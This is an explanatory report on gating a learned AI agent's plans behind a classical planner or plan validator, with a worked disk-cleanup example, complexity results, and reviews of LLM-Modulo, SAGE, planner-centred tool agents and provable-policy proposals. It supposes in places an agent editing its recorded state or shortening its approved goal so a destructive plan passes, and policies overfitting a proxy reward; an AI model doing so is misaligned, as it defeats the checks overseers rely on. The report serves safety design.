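# Checking a learned agent's plans with a classical planner before it acts

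## What a classical planner checks and what a learned objective measures

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to find sequences of actions that lead from a known situation to a stated goal. Its standard tool, the classical planner, is a search program that uses a symbolic model of the world, which is a written list of facts and how actions change them. In most recent AI agents, a neural network trained on large amounts of data proposes the next action or a whole plan, and nobody has written down the rules it uses to rank the options.

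In some designs, a learned system proposes a plan and a symbolic program tests it before the agent acts. The agent carries out the plan only if, in the program's model of the world, it leads to a goal that people have already approved. Related designs search from the start for plans that score well on a learned measure and also pass the test. The approach has no single founding paper and no settled name. It draws on automated planning, reinforcement learning (training by reward), software agent engineering and writing on AI safety.

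Testing a plan before acting matters because some actions are irreversible. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies of agents built on large language models (LLMs, networks trained to produce text). Its examples of harm include a misconfigured software deployment, a wrong medication recommendation and an unauthorised payment. Whether a test would prevent such harm depends on what it measures, and a planner and a learned score measure very different things.

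### The planning problem

In an invented example, an agent has to free space on a full disk. One large file of private data takes up most of the room. The model describes this situation with three facts: on-disk (the file is on the disk), backed-up (a copy exists somewhere else) and space-free (the disk has room).

A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each fact is either true or false, so n facts give 2^n possible states, as Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) set out in *Goal Alignment*. Three facts give 8 states, and thirty give more than a billion. The starting state here is {on-disk}. Any fact not listed is false, so in the model no copy exists and the disk has no room.

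*On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification* (Lin, Olz and colleagues, 2024) gives each action a three lists: prec(a), the preconditions that must hold before the action can happen; add(a), the facts it makes true; and del(a), the facts it makes false. The agent's three actions include archiving, which copies the file to a private store, and publishing, which also copies it elsewhere, to a public website.

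| Action | Needs | Adds | Removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| archive | on-disk | backed-up | nothing |
| publish | on-disk | backed-up | nothing |
| delete | on-disk | space-free | on-disk |

If the preconditions of a hold in state s, the action leads to a new state s′:

s′ = (s ∖ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

The planner computes the new state by removing the facts on the action's delete list from the old state, then adding the facts on its add list. All other facts stay the same.

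The goal g is also a set of facts, and a state satisfies g when it contains all of them, whatever else is true. People have approved the goal {backed-up, space-free} for this agent. They left out on-disk because they do not mind where the file is stored as long as a copy remains.

A plan is a sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ. It is valid if every action's preconditions hold in the state produced by the previous actions, and if the final state contains g. Archive then delete is valid. Archiving changes {on-disk} to {on-disk, backed-up}, and deleting changes that to {backed-up, space-free}. Delete then archive fails at its second step because deleting removes on-disk, which archiving requires. In delete alone, the one step is allowed, but the plan fails because it ends in {space-free} and the goal also includes backed-up.

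Engineers usually write such models in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) introduces it with a delivery problem. A domain file defines the types of objects, the relations between them and the actions, such as driving a truck from one city to a connected one. A task file names the objects, the starting state (a truck in Paris carrying a package) and the goal (the package in London). The domain file describes "drive" once, with variables for the truck and the two cities, and a program fills in the variables. Ten trucks and fifty cities, each connected to every other, give 24,500 drive actions. Lin and colleagues note that the filled-in problem can be exponentially larger than the written one, which is one reason a short, readable model can still be very hard to search.

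### Finding a plan and checking one

In the disk example, the agent can reach only four of the eight states from its starting state, so a person can draw them all by hand. In general, though, finding a plan is hard. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proves that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. This makes it one of the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. Helmert and Röger (2025) explain in their lecture *Computational Complexity of Planning* that no algorithm can therefore solve every planning problem in polynomial time unless P equals PSPACE, which computer scientists usually assume is false.

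Much of the difficulty comes from the length of plans. A shortest plan never visits a state twice, so with n facts it has at most 2ⁿ − 1 steps, but even shortest plans can be exponentially long. Bylander proved that a program can still check whether a plan exists using little memory. To find out whether a plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another, the program tries every possible halfway state and checks each half in the same way. Each halving adds only a little to what the program must remember, but trying all the halfway states can take a very long time.

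The problem remains PSPACE-complete even when each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS₁¹*, were still working on the exact difficulty of the case with one precondition and one effect. Bylander found a few easy families of problems. The disk problem belongs to one of them because each action has a single precondition and the goal has a small, fixed number of facts.

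Checking a finished plan is much easier than finding one. In a single pass from the starting state, the program checks each action's preconditions against the current state and applies the formula for s′ to get the next state. After the last action, it checks whether the goal has been reached. Lin and colleagues place this task in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, both for filled-in models and for models with variables. A plan of a million steps still takes a million checks, but no search. Deciding whether a plan is the shortest possible is harder (coNP-complete), so the single-pass check can show that a plan works but not whether a shorter one exists. In hierarchical planning, where a plan must also come from breaking large tasks down by fixed recipes, even checking a plan is NP-complete in general.

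The best-known plan validator is VAL. Howey, Long and Fox (*VAL*, 2004) built it for the 3rd International Planning Competition, whose organisers had several thousand plans to check. It simulates a plan step by step and, on request, reports which action failed and why. In their example, a factory machine's start-up action has a long and complicated precondition, and the plan fails only because nobody switched the machine on. A bare "invalid" would leave a person to search for that one false condition, but VAL can identify it. Its advice names the condition to achieve but not the action that would achieve it, because finding that action can, in the worst case, require solving the planning problem again.

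A validator can check a plan without knowing how it was found. Corrêa and colleagues relied on this when they gave 360 newly generated planning tasks to several LLMs. LLMs don't guarantee that their plans are valid or that they will find a plan when one exists, so the researchers ran every plan through the validator VAL and discarded those that failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks. The best classical planner in the comparison, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. When the researchers replaced the meaningful names in the tasks with random strings, Gemini's total fell to 231, while the planner's could not change. In the same way, a small program with a precise job can check an agent's plans even if nobody fully understands the system that proposes them.

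That holds only when the agent provides a complete plan. Many agents choose one action at a time, and a validator cannot tell from a single action whether the goal will be reached. Checking that action requires a planner to search for a continuation that reaches the goal. If the agent proposes deleting the file first, the resulting state is {space-free}, where no action is possible, so the planner rejects the proposal. If the agent proposes archiving first, the planner finds that deleting the file next reaches the goal, so it accepts the proposal. This search is instant with three facts. On larger problems it is again Bylander's hard problem, and the planner may run out of time or memory before determining whether the goal is reachable, as Scorpion Maidu did on 126 of the 360 tasks. The designer has to decide what the agent does in that case.

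### What the guarantee assumes

A sound check never passes a plan that is invalid in the model. That guarantee extends to the actual disk only if the designer knows the starting state, the actions have certain effects, and the model describes those effects correctly. Each of these conditions can fail on the disk.

A validator can work correctly and still approve a plan that fails. Suppose an old inventory lists a backup that someone has since wiped. The starting state is then {on-disk, backed-up}, so a plan of delete alone leads to {backed-up, space-free} and passes, but running it destroys the only copy. Or suppose archiving sometimes fails without an error message. The check simulates a success and approves archive then delete, and the agent deletes a file it never copied. The model can also be wrong about what an action does. If deleting on this machine moves files to a recycle bin and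 frees no space, every step of the plan runs and the disk stays full. Wrong models are common, and this report discusses them later.

Other planners drop some of these assumptions, but the planning problem then becomes harder. According to results collected by Helmert and Röger, finding a plan is EXP-complete if actions can have several outcomes but the agent always sees which one occurred. If the agent sees only part of the state, the problem is 2-EXP-complete, with a doubly exponential worst-case running time. If the model includes numbers, such as fuel or money, most versions of the problem are undecidable, so no algorithm settles every case. Plain classical planning is the easiest of these problems, but Bylander's hardness result holds even with a fully known starting state and fully predictable actions.

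Howey and colleagues point out that a proof of a planner's soundness holds only under its authors' formulation of the semantics of PDDL, the modelling language. This matters little for simple actions, on which there is wide agreement, but more for actions that take time, overlap or change a quantity continuously, because the language's designers had to make choices about them that not everyone accepts. With a shared validator, everyone at least uses the same interpretation.

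Validity as defined so far depends only on the state in which a plan ends. If an agent publishes a file, deletes it from the disk and takes the web page down an hour later, the plan still meets a goal that the file not be public at the end. A condition on the whole course of a plan is called a specification. Dantas and colleagues give the typical example that authentication must come before access to data. VAL can enforce some conditions of this kind. In planning work for Beagle 2, a Mars lander, VAL's developers used it to check that a battery's charge stayed above a critical minimum throughout a period of activity. Mechergui and Sreedharan mention another option, which is to turn a condition on the course of a plan into a fact about its final state. For the file, a fact named was-public, which publishing adds and no action removes, would record in the final state that the file had been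 published.

### How people train a learned objective

A planner's goal is something that a person can write down. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) grew up around problems where people cannot easily do that. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as a method for hard-to-specify problems, since a person's preferences are often impossible to put into words. People can still compare. Shown two answers, they can usually mark the better one, and engineers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard formula:

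P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the task, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, and r is the reward model's score. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

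The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score changes none of the predictions. A score of 0.9 therefore means nothing by itself, and no value of r marks the point where an answer becomes acceptable. A goal test, by contrast, returns yes or no for a plan without comparing it with another.

The second half of the method trains the policy, the rule that picks an action in each situation, which is usually also a network. In Lambert's account, the policy produces a batch of answers to each of a set of typical tasks, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy's parameters to make good answers more likely. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise describes this step as raising the probability of preferred answers and lowering that of unfavoured ones. After many rounds, the preferences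 are built into the policy. Some methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly from the pairs of answers, so the learned objective exists only implicitly. Engineers can also use the reward model while the system is in use, sampling several answers and taking the one with the highest score.

A reward model's great advantage is that it can score any text, including considerations that no modeller thought to encode as facts. For the same reason, it will also score an impossible plan. A plan to delete a file and then archive it reads like a sensible description of tidying a disk, and training doesn't guarantee that the model will detect that the second step has no file to work on. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and warns that a policy trained too hard against it drifts away from what people wanted. One of the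 problems he lists is a bias related to answer length.

### Joining the check to the score

Write p for a plan and V(p) for its learned score. Let C(p) equal 1 if p is valid in the model and reaches the approved goal, and 0 otherwise. The design with a pre-execution check follows a single rule:

execute p only if C(p) = 1

The rule says nothing about where p comes from or what happens after a refusal. An agent that proposes one plan, fails the check and stops has done no harm, and no work either. The other design, joint search, builds the check into the choice:

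choose the p that maximises V(p) subject to C(p) = 1

If an agent submits a fixed list of candidate plans in order of score, best first, and executes the first one that passes the planner's check, it executes the plan that joint search would have chosen from that list. The results differ when the agent gives up early, or when its policy never proposes a valid plan that a wider search would have found.

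The table shows learned scores for the disk agent, which are invented like the rest of the example. It includes "delete then archive" only for comparison, without a score.

| Plan | Final state | C(p) | V(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete | {space-free} | 0 | 0.9 |
| publish, then delete | {backed-up, space-free} | 1 | 0.8 |
| archive, then delete | {backed-up, space-free} | 1 | 0.7 |
| delete, then archive | none: second step impossible | 0 | – |

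Without a check, the agent picks the highest-scoring option and deletes the only copy of the file. This can happen even when the scores aren't badly wrong. Under the preference formula, scores of 0.9 for deleting and 0.7 for archiving first mean that people would prefer deleting about 55% of the time, but an agent that maximises the score deletes every time.

The check rules out deleting alone, which leaves publishing with the best score. The agent therefore puts private data on a public website and then clears the disk, and the validator approves because the model has no fact for privacy. Archive and publish have identical lists in the table of actions, so a planner has no grounds for preferring either. Asking it for the shortest plan does not help, because both plans have two steps. A modeller who had foreseen the danger could have blocked it. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam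 and Kambhampati, 2024) explains that a PDDL goal can be a Boolean expression, so the goal could have been "backed-up and space-free and not public", provided that the model also listed public among the effects of publishing. Whether people foresee such dangers is a question about approved goals in general.

Suppose instead that the training data included enough people who objected to leaks, and that the score for publishing the file and then deleting it falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The checked agent now archives the file and deletes the original, which is what its owner wanted. An unchecked agent with the same improved scores still deletes the only copy, because deleting alone still scores 0.9. A planner without the scores might still publish the file, because it ranks the two valid plans equally.

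## The case for a symbolic checker with the last word

In the disk example, the learned scores ranked the plans and the validator decided which of them could run. Some researchers want agents in general to work this way. The learned system could propose any plan, but the agent would take an action only if a sound external check approved it.

The main advantage of a symbolic checker is that it changes what people have to trust. Nobody can list in advance the situations in which a trained network will propose a bad plan, so anyone who lets the network act directly has to rely on it in every situation. When a checker has the last word, it rejects any plan that is invalid in the domain model, and only time is lost. People still have to trust the validator, the domain model, the approved goal and the reading of the starting state, but they can inspect and test each of these, and most of that work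 stays useful when engineers replace the network.

### From proposal to action

Before the learned agent proposes a plan, a separate program records the state of the world as a list of facts. For example, it searches the disk for the file and its copies and, finding only the original, records {on-disk}. The agent should not produce or edit this list, because it could add backed-up and the checker would then let it delete the only copy. The approved goal needs the same protection. If the agent can shorten {backed-up, space-free} to {space-free}, deleting the only copy becomes a valid plan.

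The learned system then submits a plan, and a conversion program translates it into the domain model's action names. The validator simulates the plan from the recorded state. If the plan passes, the agent runs it. If not, the learned system can receive the error and try again. For "delete, then archive", the error would be that step 2 fails because on-disk is false. After a fixed number of failures, the agent does nothing or asks a person.

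The agent must not act unless the checker approves its plan. A validator crash, an unreadable plan and a search timeout should all count as refusals. If the program runs the latest plan anyway once the attempts are used up, the checker does not have the last word. The world can also change between the check and the action, so a careful designer monitors the plan while it runs.

*GAVEL* (2026) describes a loop of this kind for a robot with nine basic actions, such as grasping an object or opening a container. An LLM produces a plan for each part of the task in response to a single query. A symbolic model then simulates the plans and repairs the errors it can fix using only its action definitions. Only the remaining failures go back to the LLM, each with a structured description, up to a set number of calls.

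Sending back errors helps only if a valid plan exists. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) points out that an agent may use up its whole budget on a goal that was never achievable. A validator cannot detect this because it checks only the plans it receives and will reject them one by one. A planner that has searched every reachable state can determine whether a valid plan exists. The same paper describes a failure that a simulation does catch, in which an agent takes an illegal step but still reaches its goal. An evaluator who looks only at the final state would count that run as a success.

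### A whole plan or one action at a time

If an agent chooses one action at a time, the checker can test whether the action's preconditions hold now, which requires no search. A stronger test is whether the approved goal would still be reachable after the action.

Let R be the set of states from which some valid plan leads to the goal. The stronger test allows action a in state s if a's preconditions hold and the next state s′ is in R. The planner shows that s′ is in R by finding a plan from s′ to the goal. In the disk example, every state the agent can reach is in R except {space-free}, so the test rejects deleting a file that has no copy.

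An agent under this test never leaves R, but it may never reach the goal. Archiving requires on-disk to be true and makes no fact false, so the agent can keep archiving the same file forever. After each copy, deleting the file would still complete the task, so every action passes and the disk stays full. In computer science, a safety property means that something bad never happens, and a liveness property means that something good eventually does. Testing single actions guarantees the safety property that the agent never makes the goal unreachable. Checking the whole plan also guarantees liveness, at least within the model, because the plan is finite and ends in a goal state.

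Besides wasting time, an agent might never reach the goal. It could alternate between archiving and publishing the file indefinitely, and the goal would still be reachable after each step. A complete plan can also contain pointless steps, but it has an end, and a person can read all of it before it runs.

A designer can restore the missing guarantee by counting steps. If the planner's current continuation has k steps, the agent's next action passes only if the planner can then find a continuation with fewer than k steps. Each action therefore lowers the count by at least one, so the agent reaches the goal after at most k actions. In the disk example, the count is 2 at the start and 1 after the first copy. A second copy would leave it at 1, so the checker rejects it. This rule also rules out harmless detours, such as keeping a spare copy for safety. A simple limit on the number of actions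 is easier to build, but it guarantees only that the agent stops, not that it reaches the goal.

Whole-plan checks also have a weakness, because the later steps depend on predictions. An agent that has to look up a price before deciding what to buy cannot write the second half of its plan in full. One compromise is to validate a complete plan, run only its first action, observe the result and validate again from there.

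### LLM-Modulo

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, gave this view its best-known statement. They argue that LLMs can neither plan nor check plans by themselves, but are useful as a source of ideas. Because an LLM takes constant time to produce each token however hard the problem is, they conclude that it cannot be reasoning in a principled way, and they describe what it does as approximate retrieval. As evidence, they report that on average only about 12% of the plans from GPT-4, the best LLM in their tests, ran without errors and reached the goal. Success fell further when they disguised the names of actions and objects.

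In the LLM-Modulo framework, an LLM generates a candidate plan and a bank of critics evaluates it. Hard critics test correctness, including preconditions, timing and resource use. For problems written in PDDL, the validator VAL can run these tests. Soft critics, which can themselves be LLMs, assess matters such as style or agreement with a user's preferences. Once all the hard critics accept a plan, it can go to the user or be executed. A soft critic can therefore influence the next attempt but cannot overrule a hard critic's rejection.

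The critics can reject a plan without explanation, report its first error, or list every error. Some can also suggest part of a better plan. A controller program combines their comments into the next prompt. An expert works with an LLM to write the domain model once per domain, then approves it. The user fills in whatever the request left out, once for each problem.

Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the repeated prompting because involving them would take too much of their time and invite the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' unintended cues. Similarly, a person who keeps prompting until the plan looks right may be supplying the solution.

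Kambhampati and colleagues let an LLM guess plans and have critics check them, although they concede that a classical planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient on any problem it can solve. They argue that a planner accepts only problems that its language can express, whereas critics are easy to combine, so one can check the budget and another the timetable. They compare this to mission planning at NASA, where each reviewer can at best certify "no objection" from one point of view. The guarantee is limited in the same way, because a plan can pass every critic and still cause a kind of harm that none of them checks for.

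Soundness in this framework comes from the hard critics, while completeness, the ability to find a plan whenever one exists, depends on the LLM's guesses. On standard planning tests, with VAL returning errors for up to 15 rounds, the LLM solved 82% of problems in Blocks World, where a robot hand restacks blocks, and 70% in Logistics, where vehicles deliver packages. It solved about 10% in Mystery Blocks World, which has the same structure as Blocks World but disguises the names. Every plan the system returned was valid in the model, but it returned none for the unsolved problems.

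### The experiments with GPT-4 and its contemporaries

Later that year, *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) evaluated LLM-Modulo more fully, on four scheduling tasks. In Travel Planner, the LLM must produce an itinerary that meets a budget and other constraints. Trip planning involves arranging visits to between three and ten cities with limited direct flights. Meeting planning involves visiting as many friends as possible, and calendar scheduling involves finding a time when everybody is free. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of problems the LLM solved with one direct prompt, then the percentage it solved within ten rounds of criticism.

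| Task | Problems | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel Planner | 180 | 2.8 → 15.0 | 8.3 → 23.9 | 4.4 → 25.0 |
| Trip planning | 1,600 | 6.2 → 12.1 | 3.4 → 40.0 | 39.4 → 47.0 |
| Meeting planning | 1,000 | 32.8 → 51.9 | 49.1 → 59.8 | 57.1 → 69.5 |
| Calendar scheduling | 1,000 | 36.9 → 61.6 | 56.1 → 83.3 | 72.9 → 88.8 |

Every combination improved, but the hardest problems remained difficult. GPT-4o went from zero to six correct answers on the 200 trips with ten cities. Even the best system found no acceptable plan for three quarters of the travel queries. An agent that does nothing in those cases is safe but doesn't help the traveller.

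The critics in this evaluation came from the benchmarks' own scoring code, so passing them was nearly the same as being correct, and the percentages mostly measure how often the LLM found an acceptable plan within ten rounds. Few real tasks come with such code. Gundawar and colleagues also asked GPT-4 Turbo to write the critics and report that, after small corrections, these worked as well as the originals, a comparison they could make only because the originals existed.

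A critic can check less than the task requires, as in meeting planning. The goal is to see as many friends as possible, but the critic, as described, tests whether each planned meeting is feasible, so a schedule with a single easy meeting would pass. Choosing the fullest schedule requires ranking valid plans, which a pass-or-fail check cannot do.

If an LLM could check its own plans reliably, nobody would need the outside program. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) tested whether a 2023 version of GPT-4 could check its own answers, using 100 problems of each of four kinds. The Game of 24 requires combining four numbers to make 24, and graph colouring requires colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points match. The other two kinds were Blocks World and its disguised version.

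In one set-up, GPT-4 judged and criticised its own answers for up to 15 rounds. In another, a sound program judged the answers and returned the errors to GPT-4. In a third, the researchers gave GPT-4 no criticism and kept sending it the original prompt until the sound program accepted an answer or the tries ran out. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Problem | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound check, first error returned | Sound check, 15 fresh tries | Sound check, 25 fresh tries |
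|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocks World | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Disguised Blocks World | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

Self-checking made three of the four results worse than a single answer. GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colourings, so it usually discarded a right answer and went on to a wrong one. When a check decides whether an agent can act, wrongly accepting a plan matters more than wrongly rejecting one. In Blocks World, GPT-4 approved 64 of 345 invalid plans, about 19%.

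Simple resampling kept most of the gain from a sound check, and Stechly and colleagues conclude that the gain came largely from having enough guesses and a reliable way to recognise a good one. Their Blocks World results support this less clearly, because naming the first mistaken step brought the score to 87%, compared with 60% for saying only that the plan was wrong and 68% for 15 fresh tries. Gundawar and colleagues likewise found, in calendar scheduling with GPT-4o mini, that one specific criticism worked better than a bare refusal and about as well as a full list. Specific feedback can reduce the number of attempts needed, but the guarantee does not depend on it.

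These percentages are all out of date. The claim that LLMs lack the raw ability to plan is now hard to defend, since Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more planning tasks than the best classical planner in the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues. Results for agents are less favourable. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, from October 2026, reports little evidence that prompting strategies or agent architectures give LLM-based systems planning competence. In its tests of agents that act through tools, a single action with unmet preconditions ends the run and counts as a safety violation.

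The argument for an outside check holds up better than the argument that LLMs cannot plan. Gemini still left 115 of Corrêa and colleagues' tasks unsolved. The check is less disruptive when the proposer is usually right, because it refuses fewer plans, but the user still needs some way to recognise the wrong ones.

### SAGE

A symbolic check can be small. In *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026), the check is about 250 lines of hand-written rules that stand between an LLM and a simulated household robot. The symbolic state has only five fields: where the robot has arrived, what it has found, what it is holding, which containers are open and which devices are on.

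The algorithm simulates a plan step by step, as VAL does, and looks up a rule for each verb. It stops at the first action whose preconditions fail and records the step, the action and the type of error. The robot must have found an object and have an empty hand before it can pick the object up, and it must have opened a container before it can put something inside. If a plan takes a potato out of the fridge before opening the door, it fails and the LLM receives the specific reason.

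SAGE divides a task into two to five sub-goals, and after a failure the LLM rewrites only the remaining steps of the sub-goal that failed. Bui and colleagues tested this by causing one failure in the middle of each task. Every method recovered every time, but SAGE needed an average of 1.18 LLM calls, compared with 2.87 to 3.71 for methods that rewrote the whole remaining plan.

When the permitted rewrites run out, the planning algorithm, as printed, adds the latest version to the plan without checking it again, so the check does not have the last word during planning. The protection comes from the gate, which applies the same rules again to each step immediately before the robot would carry it out.

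Bui and colleagues tested this gate on 38 tasks in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms, running several planning methods and four LLMs with and without the gate. The gate blocked 206 actions whose preconditions did not hold. They measured the share of steps that the simulator accepted, because the gate never receives that signal and so was not being judged by its own rules. When an LLM wrote its plan in one go, the gate raised that share by 10.7 percentage points. For more structured planners, the gain was between 1.6 and 8.1 points and not statistically significant, since their plans contained fewer errors for the gate to catch. The check took 0.008 milliseconds per plan on a small on-board computer.

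Bui and colleagues call the blocked actions unsafe, but most of the errors their rules describe would make a robot fail at a task rather than cause serious harm. None of the rules they list would stop the robot from putting a phone in a microwave and switching it on, if it found and opened the microwave first. The five fields cannot represent the resulting damage.

The gate also does not test whether a plan reaches its goal. Bui and colleagues compared SAGE with and without the verifier on 305 tasks from VirtualHome, a separate household benchmark with its own simulator. The verifier removed redundant steps, and the share of plans that could run rose by 3.6 and 3.7 points for the two smallest models but fell by 1.5 points for a larger one. The share of plans that achieved the goal did not change. Checking preconditions one at a time produces plans that run, which is a much weaker result than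 a whole-plan check is meant to give. All the tests were run in simulation.

### Letting the planner choose the steps

In the LessWrong post *LLM+Planners hybridisation for friendly AGI*, a user called installgentoo proposes that a classical planner, such as Fast Downward, decide what the agent does rather than only veto its plans. An LLM would first translate the agent's surroundings into STRIPS, the predecessor of PDDL, and a program would turn the resulting plan into commands or ordinary language. In support, the author argues that people keep getting around LLMs' training with clever prompts, and that there is no reason to expect such training to carry over to larger models.

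The design's safety would come from hard constraints on the planner. One version uses a formal definition of not harming humans, but somebody would have to write that definition, and a commenter doubted that anyone could. The other version applies sentiment analysis, a learned judgement of tone, to each step of the plan, which makes the check depend on a learned score again.

The author's doubts are about the planner. STRIPS is a very primitive language, and people would have to develop planners for richer languages almost from scratch. A naive version would also suffer a combinatorial explosion almost immediately, with too many possible states to search. The proposal calls this a possible repeat of the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods built on human knowledge tend to lose to general ones that use more computing power. Giving the LLM more of the planning work might help, but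 that would bring back the opaque system that the design was meant to contain.

The only evidence the author cites is a paper on LLM+P, an earlier system that uses an LLM to translate a planning problem into PDDL for a classical planner. Kambhampati and colleagues object that designs like this reduce the LLM to a translator and inherit all the limits of the planner's language. Dantas and colleagues identify errors of meaning as the main difficulty in the translation. In the SAGE experiments, LLM+P and a second system produced valid plans that involved only 61% to 77% of the objects the tasks called for, compared with 87% to 88% for SAGE.

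*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a more modest planner-centred design for agents that use software tools. The design deals with both of the LessWrong author's doubts by leaving most of the world out of the model. A fixed program, with no LLM, turns the list of available tools into planning actions, with each tool's required inputs as preconditions and its possible outputs as effects. The facts record only that a value, such as a latitude, is available, not what the value is or which city it belongs to.

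Suppose a user wants Monday's forecast for Paris and Nice, and Tuesday's for Nice. An LLM sets one goal for each of the three forecasts. The planner searches breadth-first, trying shorter plans before longer ones, and finds a plan with five actions: one city lookup, one date conversion and three forecasts. One lookup is enough in the planner's model because any city's coordinates make the fact "latitude available" true.

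The agent executes only the first action of this plan before the loop continues. An LLM chooses the action's inputs. For each one, it must cite a passage in the conversation or a field in an earlier tool's response, or use a default that the application allows. A program then checks the action's preconditions, the format and sources of the inputs, and the application's authorization rules. If every check passes, the agent makes the call. The program updates the state from the actual response and searches again if the call failed or the rest of the plan is no longer valid.

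When the agent turns to Nice, it has coordinates only for Paris. The LLM can then propose up to four supporting actions, and the program accepts them if they and the rest of the plan are valid together. This turns the five planned actions into seven calls. The program doesn't check whether an addition is needed, so a redundant second lookup for Paris passes as easily as the lookup for Nice, as Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge. This working system therefore has the same problem as the endless archiving in the disk example, but a limit of 32 decisions per turn stops it.

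The search is also limited to 2,048 expanded states. If the planner explores every reachable state without finding a plan, it reports that none exists. If it reaches the limit first, it reports only that it reached the limit. In both cases the turn ends and the agent tells the user which work remains undone. Only the first report proves that the request is impossible, and only for the tools as the program describes them. Shrestha and colleagues did not measure how often each outcome occurs.

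They compared the system with an ordinary agent that calls tools in a loop, using three LLMs and four benchmarks:

- On 120 scenarios from ToolSandbox, which simulates a phone's functions, scores rose by 13.9 to 28.9 points.
- On 250 multi-step travel requests from ComplexFuncBench, the success rate rose by 5.2 to 10.8 points.
- On 200 conversations from BFCL, a test of tool calling over several turns, accuracy rose by 6.0 to 18.0 points.
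- On 114 retail customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, the success rate rose by 8.8 to 14.0 points.

The clearest gain came in scenarios where one action can undo the conditions another needs. On the simulated phone, sending a message requires mobile service, and the agent has to deal with low-battery mode before it can switch the service on. In these scenarios, the system scored 98.4 with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, while the ordinary agent scored 62.8. Giving the ordinary agent the same rules in written notes raised its score to 79.6. Enforcing the rules and planning with them added almost 19 points more.

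In another experiment, Shrestha and colleagues replaced the planner with an LLM but kept the validation step, so that a learned system proposed plans and a program checked them. The planner's advantage over the LLM was between 4.4 and 16.8 points with gpt-oss-20b, and between −0.1 and 4.8 points with GPT-5 mini, the strongest of the three models. When plans are checked, whether a planner or an LLM writes them seems to matter less as the LLM gets better, although three models are weak evidence for a trend.

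The design leaves two parts of the pipeline to an LLM's judgement. An LLM infers the goals from the user's request, and no person approves its reading before the agent acts. An LLM also judges whether a result is what the user wanted, but only after the call, which is too late if the agent has cancelled the wrong order. Authorization is the stage that could prevent such a mistake, but Shrestha and colleagues leave its rules to whoever builds the application. They did not test the system against malicious instructions or evaluate how safe it would be in use, so their scores are evidence that planning helps an agent finish its tasks, but little evidence of how much harm the check would prevent.

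## The case for proving a policy against a model of the world

A planner that approves plans one at a time relies on actions having fixed effects and must run again for every new plan. Some researchers want a stronger check for very capable AI systems. Before such a system acts, they want a proof that its whole policy keeps its behaviour within agreed limits in every situation the world model contains.

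David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, proposed a design of this kind in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. AI services would build a formal model of the world from scientific data, and people would review it much as programmers review each other's code. Other services would help people state, in the model's language, which outcomes they want and which to rule out. A powerful AI system would then search for a policy that meets this specification, and a checker would accept the policy only if it came with a proof that it does. Finally, representatives of the people affected would read reports on the policy and decide whether to use it.

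In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple accepts that a policy's plans may be too complex for any team to check. He hopes a team can instead check the specification and the ontology, meaning the kinds of things the world model can describe. He argues that scientific principles and requirements are generally far simpler than engineering blueprints.

### From a list of actions to a policy

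Suppose that archiving the file in the disk example fails without warning 2% of the time. A fixed plan to archive the file and then delete the original would lose the file in one run out of fifty, because it cannot react to the failure. A policy can try to read the copy back after archiving, then delete the original if the copy looks sound or archive again if it doesn't. This check always recognises a good copy, but when the copy is missing, it wrongly reports a good one 1% of the time. Both failure rates are invented.

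The goal has to change too, into a specification that covers the whole run and allows for chance. Probabilistic temporal logic is a formal language for such conditions, with symbols for "at some point" and "always". If "lost" means that the file is neither on the disk nor backed up, a limit on losing it is:

P(F lost) < 0.001

F stands for "at some point in the future", so the probability of ever losing the file must be below one in a thousand. An agent that does nothing would meet this condition, so the specification needs a second part, which might require the agent to free the space with probability at least 0.98.

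Each round of archiving and reading back has a 0.02 × 0.01 chance of losing the file and a 0.02 × 0.99 chance of leading to another round. Adding up all the possible rounds gives:

P(F lost) = 0.0002 / (1 − 0.0198) ≈ 0.0002

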